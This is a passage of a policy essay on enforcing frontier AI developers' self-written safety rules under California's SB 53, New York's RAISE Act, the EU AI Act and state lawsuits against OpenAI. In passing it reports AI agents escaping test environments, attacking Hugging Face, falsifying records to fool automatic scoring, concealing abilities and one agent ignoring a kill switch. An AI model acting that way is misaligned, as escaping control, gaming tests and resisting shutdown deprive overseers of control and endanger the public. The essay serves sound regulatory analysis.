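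The comparison is weakest across borders. American utilities all answered to the NRC, and a foreign broker that wants American customers has to accept American rules. Responsible Care has spread to 53 countries, so companies in rival states can share a voluntary code. But it works through national associations and has struggled to show results even in one country. An American AI body could perhaps keep a Chinese developer that refused inspection out of the US market, but it could not stop that developer from training a dangerous model at home or publishing it for anyone to download.

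## How law can enforce rules that companies write

Legislators can give outsiders some power over a frontier developer without writing its technical rules. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described one way, which they called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes rules for its own circumstances and submits them to a public authority, which can reject them as too weak. The company's compliance staff check that everyone follows the rules, and government inspectors check the compliance staff. If the company breaks a rule, the state can punish it as if legislators had written the rule.

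Ayres and Braithwaite expected companies to write rules that suited their business better than general ones and to update them faster than a government could. They also expected some companies to write rules that were easy to evade, which is why the authority needs the power to reject such rules. Reading a separate rulebook for every company would be a heavy burden in an industry with thousands of firms, but a much lighter one in frontier AI, where there are only a handful.

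California and New York make frontier developers write rules and can punish them for breaking those rules. Neither state lets an official reject a rule for being too weak.

### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, the law covers any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A startup with a frontier model and little revenue still has to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the section on fines covers only large developers, so the startup would face no fine under SB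 53 for ignoring these duties.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

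SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. The law doesn't specify where a threshold should be or how well a safeguard has to work. A company that rarely used outside evaluators could arguably comply by describing that as its approach.

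When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played in them. A system card can contain all of this. The company may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it has to describe the kind of information it removed and keep the original for five years. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

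A company can still change its framework whenever it likes, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. This only partly addresses the complaint by Stelling and colleagues that outsiders often can't tell why a company weakened a commitment, because the justification can come after the change and no official has to find it convincing.

SB 53 also requires developers to report four kinds of incident:

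- theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

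The attack on Hugging Face seems to have met none of these descriptions. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Nobody is known to have been physically hurt, so it did not qualify as a loss of control. Some agents falsified records, but the outside investigators thought the agents were mostly trying to fool the test's automatic scoring. The gap is partly deliberate. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, a late change to the bill limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. That spares companies from reporting every malfunction, but it also excludes near misses, which offer a chance to fix a problem before anyone gets hurt.

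In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might help prevent a catastrophe but might also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

### What counts as a breach

A large developer breaches SB 53 if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The amount depends on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The bill originally allowed $10 million.

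A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company that California can fine. The attorney general might be able to count one episode as several violations, but the total would probably still be small compared with what a leading developer earns by launching a model a month earlier. The law will therefore probably deter companies mainly through investigations and publicity.

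Late in the process, legislators also exempted misleading statements that a company made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption doesn't cover violations of the framework itself. A company that sincerely misreads its own rule can therefore still be in breach, though a court would first have to decide what the rule meant.

### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

That question came up within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* presents it as the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

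The watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards that a High rating required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the allegedly missing safeguards as protections against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI had other safeguards, according to *Cyber Safety*, its page for software developers. The company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as one to steal passwords. Automated monitors also looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to a less capable model. These measures make it harder for a criminal to misuse GPT-5.3-Codex, but they would do much less to prevent it from misbehaving while working for an honest user.

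OpenAI replied that its framework required the extra protections only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card. It had also concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but it had no definitive way to measure it.

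Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not be sure the new one fell short. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Gallagher lists the case under "evading the rules" in an account of the Midas Project's findings.

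The last of these criticisms is the most persuasive. OpenAI may always have intended its reading of the rule, and it did publish that reading, but only when it released the model, so no one could challenge it beforehand. SB 53 would have let OpenAI amend its framework before the release and justify the change in public. Instead, the company decided both what its rule meant and whether the model met the condition, using tests that it admitted were only proxies.

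The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no official finding on the allegation seems to have been published since. A court might reasonably have sided with either party, but under SB 53 it could have decided only whether OpenAI had broken its own rule. OpenAI would still have been free to decide whether a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, autonomous or not, should need safeguards against its own misbehaviour. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said an actual violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

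### What other legislatures add

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53 and also requires a published framework. The RAISE Act requires companies to describe their measures "in detail", while SB 53 requires them to describe only their approach. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days allowed under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

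The RAISE Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee compliance, funded by fees on large developers. This office may matter more than the larger fines, because its specialist staff can compare companies' frameworks and ask why they differ. If no official has the job of reading the frameworks, a vague one can go unchallenged for years.

However, New York's legislators gave up the strongest part of their bill in negotiations with the governor. The version they passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have judged the model itself. Under the final law, a developer can follow every procedure it has described and still release a model that most people would consider too dangerous.

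SB 53 doesn't require a developer to hire anyone to check that it follows its framework, so the state depends on employees, journalists and watchdogs to notice a breach. Annual audits, the subject of Illinois's SB 315, would give someone the job of checking. Two bills introduced in California in 2025 dealt with who should do such work. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state. SB 813 in its original form would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, much like the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed. It would also have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits, which would encourage companies to seek certification but make a lenient certifier more valuable to them.

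The European Union comes closest to the approach in *Responsive Regulation*. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show they comply. Under the code, a company writes its own safety framework and sends it to the EU's AI Office, along with a report on each model that explains why the risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

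A company can use a framework without the AI Office's prior approval. But since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the office, has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million.

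| Law | What the company writes | Can an authority reject it? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework that describes its approach to ten subjects | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar framework, "in detail" | No approval needed | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | A safety framework and a report on each model | Not in advance, but the Commission can order changes later | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

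The American laws may also not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. His order can't repeal a state law, but a federal statute can override one, and SB 53 itself gives way to federal law where the two conflict. The FRONTIER Act would replace the state laws, so safety advocates have good reason to examine what it would require instead.

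### Treating a broken promise as deception

Companies have also made promises that these laws don't require. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break some of these promises, because federal law bans deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Suppose a developer tells hospitals that it never releases a model until outsiders have tested it, and then skips the tests for its newest one. The FTC could argue that hospitals bought the model partly because of that promise.

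The FTC's case against Facebook shows both the strength and the slowness of this remedy. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. It accepted an order about its future conduct but paid no fine. The FTC later found that Facebook had violated the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, so the penalty came only after a second offence, seven years after the settlement, which is a long time in AI.

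Deception law also does more to protect the people who hear a company's promises than the people its models endanger. A patient whose hospital is attacked with the help of an AI model may never have heard of the developer's promise. A company can also usually avoid a deception charge by openly dropping a promise before acting against it. Anthropic announced that it no longer promised to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, so it would be hard to argue that a later decision not to pause deceived anyone who had read the new policy.

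### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

States have their own laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, and several have used them against OpenAI. In August, state attorneys general complained in a letter that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). At the end of September, California subpoenaed the company about the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with Californian law (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

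California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. If the state can prove this, it will have used a general law on business conduct to punish a company for breaking its own rules.

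California wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That is far below the maximum under SB 53, though a court might count a great many violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants court orders that would change how the company works, which could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties.

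California's other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This claim doesn't depend on any promise, so a company could not escape it by making fewer promises. A judge would have to weigh the benefits of AI research against its risks, with few precedents to help.

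OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He said the company took the problem seriously and had engaged constructively with the attorney general. He has a point about the industry, since Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems. But the state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted communications. The attorney general's office told the Los Angeles Times that it did not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

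The 80 incidents the state cites are losses of control that OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit mainly concerns ChatGPT's effect on the public and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Florida's attorney general has since asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A judge could therefore require a kind of outside check that no American legislature has imposed.

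Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, went further in November and asked a California court for an order against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The nonprofits can fairly ask why a company should be free to create a danger it describes in these terms. But executives will learn to stop giving candid warnings if those warnings become the main evidence against them. The nonprofits also have to show that they lost money or property, which this law requires of private plaintiffs but not of the attorney general.

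### Who could stop a model

Fines and lawsuits mostly come after the harm. Several proposals would instead let someone outside the company stop a model, and they differ mainly in what happens while the decision is pending.

Amodei's June licensing proposal and Anthropic's October draft bill place the burden of uncertainty on opposite sides. Under the licensing proposal, a model would have to wait for outside testing, so delay would hurt the developer and give it a strong reason to supply the evidence quickly. Under the draft bill, the model would stay in use until the government won in court. The speed limits on self-improving AI in Amodei's November essay would apply earlier than either, during development, because waiting to test until just before release would be too late.

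California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A legal power to order a shutdown is useful only if the developer can shut the system down. Tom's Hardware reports that one of OpenAI's agents got past several safeguards and failed to respond when a kill switch was activated. If that is accurate, regulators should require companies to prove that their shutdown procedures work before anyone needs them, just as building owners have to test fire alarms.

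An emergency power and a licence also address different problems. An official with a kill switch can act when agents are visibly attacking other computers, but would not know to use it on a model that has learned to conceal its abilities. Testing before release has at least some chance of detecting that concealment.

### Vague promises and rules that age

Punishing companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write vague ones. It is almost impossible to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, but easy if it promised to keep a model from the public until it refused 95% of harmful requests and then released it at 91%. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests this concern is real, since OpenAI's defence depended partly on the ambiguity of its wording. A careful company with a detailed framework could also face more legal risk than a careless one with a short,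 vague framework.

Legislators can reduce this problem without writing the technical rules. New York's requirement to describe measures "in detail" is a start, but somebody has to enforce it. Courts could also interpret an unclear safety rule against the company that wrote it, as they often do with unclear terms in an insurance policy. OpenAI would then have had a strong reason to fix its wording before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The most direct solution is to let an authority send back any framework too vague to enforce.

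The opposite worry is that rules fixed in law become outdated. SB 53 had been in force for barely six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the law's list of reportable incidents didn't cover the attack. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review every year whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit. But the department can only recommend changes, and it doesn't have to review the definition of a reportable incident.

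This is a good argument against putting test scores or particular safeguards in a statute, but a much weaker one against letting an official reject a company's framework, because the official can ask for more as the technology changes. The official would need enough expertise to recognise a weak threshold. The official might also be too lenient with companies, or use the power against one the government dislikes. Written reasons for each decision and a right to appeal would help with both dangers. A company might also treat approval as proof that its model is safe, so an approved framework should not protect it from liability if the model causes harm.
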